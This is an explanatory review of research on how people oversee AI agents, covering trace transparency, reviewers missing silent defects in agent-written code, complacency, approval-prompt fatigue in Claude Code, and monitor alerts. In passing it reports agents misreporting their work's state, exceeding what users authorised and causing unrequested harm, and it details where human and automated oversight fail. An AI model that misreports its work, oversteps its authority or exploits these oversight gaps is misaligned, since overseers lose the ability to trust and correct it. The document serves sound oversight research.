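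Differences in reliability are a less convincing explanation. The advice in the 2024 vehicle experiment was right 75% of the time, and the Army's automation was designed to score about 80%, although the two percentages measure different things. But reliability may affect which errors transparency helps people catch. In another study described in the 2024 paper, Gegoff and colleagues told participants how reliable the system was before each set of missions. More transparency helped participants reject wrong advice when they knew the system was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. In the second case, they may have examined the reasons less closely because they expected the advice to be right.

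*The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that transparency improved accuracy only for participants who scored higher on a measure of attention. If this also holds for code review, showing a system's reasoning may be least useful to reviewers who have trouble dividing their attention.

In an experiment in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), people examined extra information more closely when the system gave no recommendation, but the information improved their performance only when the system gave one. A long log with no conclusion could therefore take up a reviewer's attention without improving the review, although adding a conclusion might encourage the reviewer to agree too readily.

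People can read some explanations before they start a task, so that the explanations don't compete with it for attention. Pharmer and colleagues had 72 students steer a ship to avoid collisions, with the help of an aid that was right on 28 of the 32 occasions when a turn was necessary. Before starting, the students learned which factors the aid considered, including the rules for passing other ships. They followed its advice more often than participants in an earlier experiment, and performed better. But the earlier aid did not consider the passing rules, so the students may have followed the new one because its advice made more sense to them, not because they had read the explanation. In a second experiment, displaying the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit.

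## What reviewers miss when they check an agent's work

Most of the transparency experiments put people in charge of vehicles or industrial plants, but two studies from 2026 tested people checking the work of AI agents. In one, employees of a technology firm judged answers that an agent had found on the web. In the other, programmers reviewed code that an agent had just written. Participants in both studies missed many errors, often while feeling confident in their judgment.

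### Small errors in a long trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. One panel of the interface describes the agent's plan and each of its actions, and another shows the browser or screenshots of it.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. Online pizza orders failed in only 1 of 9 completed attempts. The result was wrong in 5 of 10 attempts to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In 6 of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

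In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the basket contained three items and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

False reports like this are common among the faults that developers complain about. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions with coding agents for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected. In 23% of the 16,118 episodes they found, the agent had misreported the state of its work, for example by claiming success too early. That share grew over time, although the episodes became rarer overall. The count leaves out false reports that developers believed.

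Participants in the first Magentic-UI study found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter summaries. Its participants judged whether finished answers were correct and could still open the full trace.

| Summary | Contents | Wrong answers spotted | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
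| Citation | A short text justifying the answer, with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | The requirements for a correct answer, and the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

The flowchart seems to have worked worst because it drew attention to the agent's method. Six participants accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable to them. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly inferred the quality of the code from the quality of the plan, though an agent can execute a step badly even when its plan is sensible.

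The ranking of the designs is uncertain, however, because each design had its own questions, and some questions may have been harder than others. Participants also spent over two minutes longer on each answer with the specification. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation. The extra reading may have exposed some of the errors.

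### A faster interface with the same catch rate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Readers could click on a requirement or an assumption to see the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

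When participants correctly identified an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the plain trace. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% without it. The published percentages and average ratings also reveal how many errors people caught:

| | Plain trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers spotted | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
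| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The catch rate was therefore 54% with both interfaces. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants had rejected with the plain trace.

With the plain trace, people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so lower confidence was a sign that an answer might be wrong. With the new interface, this difference disappeared. Confidence in wrong answers rose by 0.85 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.88), and the interval only just excludes zero. The evidence that people found errors faster is weaker because the interval for that effect includes zero.

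The green check marks may explain the higher confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green check mark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the marks contributed to the problem, but they did not test a version without them.

The links also led only to things the agent had done or seen. In one case in the study, the agent wrongly answered that no film met a list of conditions, when *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. If an agent never opens the right page, its trace contains nothing to highlight. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. Others checked whatever was easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

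The comparison may also understate how much a better interface can help. Participants could use the web, and many did the task themselves, which would have reduced any difference between the two versions.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy among 86 programmers who judged assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a criterion (c) of about 0.3, so participants were poor at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones and leaned towards accepting them. They took an average of 97 seconds when they accepted an incorrect assertion and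 123 seconds when they identified one.

Some of the assertions came with a comment in plain English. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. Accuracy was 54% with these incomplete comments and 63% with none, but that difference was not statistically reliable. Accuracy was reliably lower only when compared with comments that described the assertion exactly.

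### Code that is wrong while the checks pass

A silent defect is an error that the available checks don't detect, like the missing permission check on the invoice page. Dissanayake and colleagues planted silent defects in code and had 36 programmers review it. Most of them rated their Python skills as intermediate.

Each participant did six short tasks. In each one, an agent wrote a function, and the participant could read and edit it, run it on their own examples, reread the requirements or question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before the participant could submit it. Participants could not see what was tested, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

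The agent's first version was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it visibly failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result (39%).

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |
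| List who attended each class | Drops members from every class after their first | 3 of 12 |
| Show each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge tags regardless of capital letters | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

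Success ranged from 8% to 75% across defects, so the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. The hardest defect was a single-character error, a "less than or equal to" sign where the code needed "less than".

More skilled programmers also resolved more of their silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

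### Where the checking broke down

Few participants missed a defect because they did no checking of their own. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in each of the 71 tasks, using their messages to the agent, the code they ran and recordings of the session. In 65 tasks, participants did something beyond the required checks. The 43 misses break down as follows:

| What happened | Missed defects |
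|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| The participant checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

General checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. Neither would necessarily have exposed the defect in the charges task. Testing a cancelled charge would have been more relevant, but the code handled cancellations correctly. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed the defect, because the total should have been zero. To choose that test, the participant had to ask specifically what happens to refunds. The equivalent test for the invoice page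 is to log in as one customer and try to open another's invoice.

In 29 of the 43 misses, participants never tested a risk specific to the task. Some let the agent choose the tests. This can work if the reviewer understands what the tests cover, but an agent that has misread a requirement may repeat the misreading in its tests.

In the five cases of unrecognised evidence, participants ran code whose output exposed the defect but did not realise what the output meant, much like the radiologists who looked at the gorilla without reporting it. Displaying the output more prominently might not have helped them, but showing the expected result beside it might have.

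After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions were correct. In the second round, they resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks (92% did in the first round and 91% in the second), but they became better at interpreting what they found. When their checks exposed a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. Every participant had both practice and feedback, so either could explain the improvement.

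These stages also depend on the researchers' judgment of what each action was for. When a second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the material, the two agreed 75% of the time.

### Confidence, time and bodily signs

Participants rarely knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for missed ones. Learning their first-round results barely changed their confidence.

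Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But the ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, so a 4 from one reviewer did not mean more checking than a 3 from another.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went to fixing the defect and retesting the code. Time was also a poor guide to success across tasks. The task about charges took 6.1 minutes on average and had the highest success rate, while the one about class times took 8.7 minutes and had the lowest. Requiring reviewers to spend at least eight minutes on each change would therefore not ensure that they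 find the error.

Participants who resolved a defect also spent more of the task without typing than those who did not (62% compared with 43%). They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses. How much an overseer types, or how many messages they send the agent, is not a reliable sign of whether they are checking its work.

Neither gaze nor heart measures reliably predicted when someone would miss a defect. Across all participants, people's eyes paused on fewer points per minute when they resolved a defect than when they missed one, but among the 16 who resolved one and missed one, they paused on more when they resolved it. Heart and breathing data from a watch showed no reliable difference between resolved and missed defects. All these measures were averaged over whole tasks, which could hide a brief lapse in attention at the critical moment.

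### After a visible failure

A visible failure may make people check the next piece of work more closely. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly renewed people's scrutiny and that one success was enough to weaken it again. This would fit research on complacency, the tendency to check a reliable system less than one should.

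The evidence for such a rapid decline is thin, as the researchers acknowledge, because the 11 tasks with a correct one in between came from only six people. The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The paper gives a catch rate of 40% for all 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure in the same round, which is 14 catches, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing catch belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

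Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure (40%) than on those that came before one (39%). But this is a weak test because it considers each round separately, although every participant had already encountered a visible failure in the first round before starting the second.

### What a passing check is evidence of

One participant said of the required checks and some test cases that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The checks provided evidence, but not about the requirement that the code violated.

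The invoice page can illustrate the mistake with some invented numbers. Suppose that 20% of an agent's changes crash and that 10%, independently, lack a permission check. The tests catch every crash but never try to open another customer's invoice. Before the tests run, the chance that a change has neither fault is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. After they pass, it is 90%, so the reviewer is right to be more confident in the change as a whole. The chance of a missing permission check follows from Bayes' rule:

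P(fault given a pass) = P(pass given the fault) × P(fault) ÷ P(pass) = 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 10%

If the tests don't cover permissions, a change without a permission check passes as often as any other, so a pass doesn't change the chance that the check is missing. The remaining risk is in what the tests left out, and the reviewer should look there next. A reviewer who treats the pass as a general sign of quality will stop looking when the only faults left are those that a person has to find. The green check marks in the web study and the plans that looked reasonable may have misled people in the same way.

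Silent defects are also common outside the laboratory. *SoK* (2026) examined code repairs from a cybersecurity competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. Manual review found that 20 of 53 repairs by Claude Code and 26 of 57 by another agent were faulty despite passing all automatic validation. Some stopped a program from crashing without fixing the underlying error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, in which stronger tests exposed 345 solutions that had wrongly counted as passing. The paper recommends treating a passing solution as a hypothesis about correctness.

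A passing test result can also go out of date if the agent then changes the code. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that kept working after their own tests had passed. One agent changed its code after the pass in 40% of the runs analysed for such changes, and another using the same language model did so in 10%. Reviewers therefore need to know which version of the code a passing result refers to.

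Many reviewers say they are already cautious about trusting passing tests. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review changes written by people and by AI. For AI-written changes, 55% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves gave them enough evidence to approve, compared with 29% for human-written ones. They also relied less on test coverage when the changes were written by AI.

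The programmers in the laboratory had also been warned about the limits of the checks, yet they missed most of the silent defects. The practitioners' answers may still be right, because the two groups differed and some of the programmers said the tasks felt unimportant. But a reviewer who knows that tests are incomplete still has to work out what is missing to find a defect, as one participant did after noticing that the supplied example never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters.

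### Distraction or false reassurance

Neither study can show how many errors people missed because their attention was divided, since neither had a baseline in which people reviewed the output alone. In the web study, participants had the agent's trace with both interfaces. In the programming study, they always had the checks and the agent's messages as well as the code.

The breakdown of the 43 missed defects is only weak evidence of why participants missed them. Six participants stopped after the required checks, which looks like false reassurance. The 23 general checks are harder to interpret. A participant may have thought the code was probably fine and a quick test would do, or may have been too occupied with the agent's messages to think of a better test. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased people's workload when they were trying to understand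 code, and argues that managing the AI adds a second task, but it does not show whether that task makes reviewers miss defects.

Hiding the check results from half the participants would test whether those results falsely reassure reviewers, and removing the agent's messages would test whether the messages distract them. To detect a rise in the catch rate from 39% to 54%, each condition would need more than twice as many silent defects as Dissanayake and colleagues had in their whole study.

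## Why checking declines when the agent is usually right

The programmers who reviewed an agent's functions may have checked less closely after the agent got a task right. Older research on automation also suggests that people check less as a system keeps succeeding. It describes two declines that are easy to confuse because both lead to missed errors.

Complacency means checking a system less than its error rate warrants, and it depends on what people expect of the system and on their other tasks. The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare events the longer they keep watch, and it can happen without any automation. A reviewer who approves a change to the invoice page at the start of the day with barely a check, because the agent's last fifty changes were fine, may be complacent. A reviewer who misses a deleted file after watching the log for an hour has more likely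 lost vigilance. A break might restore the second reviewer's attention, but it wouldn't change what the first expects of the agent.

### Four gauges and a green light

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments on complacency. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions of a computer flight simulation. They tracked a target and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed.

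*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of the two experiments in more detail. The 24 participants watched four meters with constantly moving pointers. Sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, a pointer shifted away from its normal position. The automation usually lit a red lamp and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. The reviewer of the invoice page is in much the same position, because the tests still pass and only the code shows the fault.

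For the first group, the automation caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, 14 of 16 for half of the people and 9 of 16 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. Average reliability was about 72% in both groups.

People whose automation varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while detection stayed low in the group with constant reliability. The gap was not significant in the first ten minutes but was in all 11 later blocks. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up. Both groups did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the better monitors had not neglected those tasks.

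Within the constant-reliability group, people whose automation missed 7 of 16 malfunctions did not monitor it significantly better than people whose automation missed 2. The experiment divided only 24 people among four schedules, so it could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference. But the result suggests that predictability can make people complacent even when a system is often wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected constancy to matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people initially form a fixed view of a device, which repeated, unchanging encounters reinforce.

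### Why the other tasks matter

The drop in detection depended on people having both other tasks to do and automation to rely on. When monitoring was the only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. During practice in the 1992 experiment, participants did all three tasks by hand and still detected most malfunctions.

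The instructions may explain some of this neglect, however. During practice, the researchers asked people to pay equal attention to all three tasks. Once the automation was on, they told people to focus on tracking and fuel, although they also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that people had to supervise it.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) also concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It uses a single model based on attention to explain both complacency and automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a system's advice without enough scrutiny.

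This description fits a developer who writes code while an agent works on something else well. It is less clear whether it also fits a reviewer whose only other task is to read the agent's log. Participants in the flight simulation had to keep acting on their other tasks, or the aircraft would drift off target. A reviewer doesn't have to keep acting on a log, but reading it leaves less time to read the code.

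People can become worse at monitoring the longer they watch, even without competing tasks. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) tested people in 30-minute sessions with only one automation failure. More people caught the failure when it happened in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, whether they were doing a simple monitoring task or a complex one alongside other work. People who did the complex monitoring task alone detected the failure equally well early and late. The drop on the simple task looks like a vigilance decrement, while the drop under multiple tasks could be due to complacency, lost vigilance or both.

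### When checking less is reasonable

The definition of complacency can be applied only if someone knows how much checking would have been right. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the term in accident investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki (2000), who object that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". A person watching several things has to look away from each of them some of the time, so even someone who divides attention perfectly will miss some faults that appear while they are looking elsewhere. A missed fault therefore does not by itself prove complacency.

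On this view, reading an agent's request is worthwhile only if:

chance of a fault × chance of catching it × cost of the fault > cost of reading

Suppose it takes ten seconds to read an approval prompt properly, one prompt in 5,000 is for a dangerous command, and a careful reader recognises 80% of the dangerous ones. Catching one dangerous command then takes an average of 10 × 5,000 ÷ 0.8 = 62,500 seconds, or about 17 hours, of reading. That is worthwhile if the command would delete the customers' invoices, but not if it would destroy an afternoon's work.

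Even a sensible overseer can get this calculation wrong, because people learn little about rare failures from experience. If one prompt in 5,000 is dangerous, a user has a 90% chance of seeing none among the first 500. If the rate were one in 1,000, that chance would still be 61%, even though each catch would take only three and a half hours of checking. The person who decides whether to check may also not be the one harmed, as when a developer skips the check to save ten seconds and a customer loses their privacy.

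In the 1992 experiment, neglecting the gauges probably had little consequence for participants, because any unnoticed malfunction corrected itself after ten seconds. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often people in such a simulation should look at the automated task. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation departed further from this strategy than others did, so they did monitor inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Their poor monitoring at the start may have been partly because they had not yet learned the task.

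### Mackworth's clock

Research on the vigilance decrement began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Mackworth had people watch a line that moved in regular steps like a clock hand and report the occasional double jump. Over a two-hour watch, detection fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

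According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. Overload theories hold that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them, which leads to lapses. In support, Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which harder tasks produced steeper declines, and evidence that lack of sleep makes the decline worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes experiments in which performance fell more over time when a task needed both spatial and verbal working memory than when it needed only one. An overseer who has to remember an agent's plan while picturing which folders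 it has changed would need both.

According to underload theories, watching is so dull that people get bored, respond mechanically and start thinking about something else. Support comes from studies in which people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and from studies in which more varied or engaging tasks improved performance. People also report more stray thoughts the longer they watch.

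Both theories may be right under different conditions. In one experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues describe, performance declined under low and high mental load but not under intermediate load, though researchers have not always replicated this result. According to other theories, people's resources stay constant, but people gradually direct them elsewhere. In the opportunity-cost model, for example, people unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing a task against the benefit of doing something else. This is close to Moray and Inagaki's objection, and it means that a vigilance decrement could also be a reasonable response to a task that rarely rewards attention. Klein and Feltmate doubt that researchers will ever find a single explanation.

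Hemmerich and colleagues discuss Hancock's argument that experimenters create the vigilance decrement by requiring people to keep watch under artificial conditions. Some evidence supports this. People do better when they control the pace, and a study of people inspecting mammograms found that their ability to detect signs of cancer did not decline over time. But drivers of automated cars detect fewer critical events as time passes, even in realistic conditions. The decrement is therefore a bigger concern for live watching, where the agent sets the pace, than for reviews of finished work.

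### What happens when errors are rare

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even before they get tired. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and reported whether one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disk varied from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were more common, people detected a greater share of them but also raised more false alarms. So rarity mainly made people less willing to report a larger disk.

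People's catch rate can fall over time if they start with the wrong expectations. Someone new to a task may expect many errors and report anything doubtful. As they learn how rare errors are, they report less often and so catch fewer of them, even with no loss of attention. An analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this explanation for part of the vigilance decrement.

The same decline can also occur when people stop looking for a while. They then report fewer real targets and raise fewer false alarms, so these lapses are hard to distinguish from greater reluctance to report. *Beyond detection rate* argues that researchers can't separate these causes if they record only the detection rate.

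Errors were common in the Magentic-UI and programming studies, but most changes in everyday work are sound. If code reviewers are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare, as people looking at disks were, they would catch a smaller share of the same errors in everyday work.

### 97% approved

The largest body of data on how people check an agent's actions concerns the approval prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93% and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

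A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but points out that users of the same product reject 39% of the agent's plans and only 3% of its single actions.

The comparison shows that users don't approve everything automatically, but not that they approve too many actions. People can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, but they have few preferences about a command to run the tests. The two groups of users may also differ, since people who ask for a plan first may be those who want to scrutinise the work.

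Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic recruited through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, in which a language model reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

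Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct the full results:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having the testers review the commands that got past the automated check would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they refused 6 of those 116 commands. People who saw only a few prompts might read them more carefully, but the experiment did not test this.

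Testers also refused dangerous commands less often as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its subscription plans use the automated check by default instead of approval prompts. The company has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted runs, and it reports that business customers who adopted the new mode submit about 25% more code changes. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but notes that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

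The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they were not working on their own projects and none of their files were at risk. They may also have assumed that a test environment could not do any harm, in which case approving the command was a fair judgment and not an oversight. Some may not have recognised the command as destructive, however carefully they read it. Their expertise is uncertain, since the article describes them as professional testers and its chart caption describes them as developers.

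The artificial project also removed the main advantage a person has over an automated check, which is knowing what they asked for. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A developer who said "clean up the PR" knows whether that included overwriting the project's history, but the testers were reviewing somebody else's project and had no such knowledge. The same post says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and the August article still recommends that people review such changes themselves.

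Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for the comparison. If testers also refused 13.6% of the harmless prompts, their refusals showed no ability to recognise danger, but if they refused almost none, those who refused the dangerous command had probably understood it. The automated check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in earlier tests, but those actions came from Anthropic's staff, not from this study. A fair comparison would need both rates on the same prompts.

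The fall from 17% to 5% may also reflect differences between testers, because each saw only one dangerous command and the early and late figures therefore come from different people. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to show that command, or how many testers were in each group. Someone who approves everything without reading will get through more prompts than a careful reader, so the later group may have contained more careless people from the start.

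Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded how harmful the agent's actions were. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and developers who work on production systems may prefer manual approval because mistakes there are more serious. That would produce a gap in the same direction.

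### Habit, fatigue or rational neglect

Fatigue can explain only a small part of the testers' failures, unless their attention had already collapsed within the first few prompts. Only 17% of the testers who saw the command early refused it. If all the testers had refused at that rate, about 179 would have stopped the command instead of 143, so the decline during the session accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 misses.

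Habit is a better explanation. The prompts look alike, arrive often and nearly always get the same answer, so people may click before reading them. Testers who had used coding agents before may have already had this habit, which would explain the low refusal rate early on. Plans are longer, less frequent and different each time, so responding to them is less likely to become a reflex.

Rational neglect also fits much of the evidence. For the testers, reading prompts took time and brought no obvious benefit. Some users have deliberately chosen to check less. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. These users may have judged the risk from a few hundred uneventful prompts, so their choice was not necessarily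 a good one.

The two explanations can also apply in sequence. A user first learns, correctly, that the prompts are nearly always harmless. Approving them then becomes a habit, which persists when the user moves from a practice project to a live database. The neglect is no longer rational there, because a mistake can do more harm.

Anthropic's data can't separate these causes, but an experiment could, because each predicts a different remedy:

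| Main cause | What should make people refuse more dangerous commands |
|---|---|
| Habit | A prompt that looks different or requires a different response |
| Fatigue | A break, followed by the same prompts as before |
| Rational neglect | Higher stakes, or evidence that some prompts are dangerous |

Such an experiment would have to plant several dangerous commands per person, at random points, to show whether the same people become less careful. It would also have to record how often they refuse harmless commands. The participants should be developers working on code they care about, because otherwise they would have little reason to read the prompt under any of the three conditions.

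## How alerts change what the overseer looks at

An approval prompt appears for every action of a certain type, whereas an alert appears only when a monitor, often another language model, classifies something as suspicious. Alerts are meant to free the overseer from constantly watching the diagnostics. A reviewer who can count on an alert when the agent does something dangerous can ignore the log and read the code. But monitors raise false alarms and miss real problems, and these two errors affect the reviewer's attention differently.

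### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. A reviewer who opens the log as soon as an alert appears is complying. If they never open it without an alert, they are also relying on the monitor, like the people supervising robots who stopped watching the map once they had warnings.

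In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they give people no reason to doubt the monitor when it is silent. Misses should reduce only reliance. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tested this by tracking the gaze of 39 student pilots as each flew a simulated drone. The pilots had to report on assigned targets, search the camera image for small camouflaged objects, and watch gauges for ten system failures.

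One group had no alerts, and another heard a spoken alert or other sound for every failure. The other two groups had alerts that were only 60% reliable. One of these groups got three false alarms and one miss, and the other got three misses and one false alarm. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
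| Gaze on the gauges when not busy | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Camouflaged objects found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures looked at the gauges more than pilots with no alerts did. They also found fewer camouflaged objects, although the group differences on that task were only marginally significant. When an alert did sound, they looked at the gauges as quickly as pilots with a perfect aid did.

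In busy periods, pilots who expected false alarms took 18 seconds longer to respond to a failure than pilots with a perfect aid. About 11 of those seconds passed before they looked at the gauges, and they apparently spent the other seven checking whether the alert was true. Both groups with unreliable alerts detected far fewer failures in busy periods than the group with no alerts.

The pattern is more certain than the exact figures. Each group had only about ten pilots, and the gaze shares for all parts of the screen add up to more than 100%. Pilots without alerts also reportedly took an average of 19 seconds to look at the gauges but only 11 to respond, perhaps because the two averages cover different failures.

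### When false alarms do more damage than misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports a larger test of the theory, with many more alerts per person. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a target centred while they monitored a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge failed, meaning it left its safe range, in 40 of the 80 trials. The aid prone to false alarms announced all 40 failures but also raised an alarm in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The aid prone to misses announced only eight failures and never raised a false alarm.

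Misses affected only reliance, as the theory predicts. When an alert sounded, students whose aid was prone to misses responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with a perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Those whose aid often gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds.

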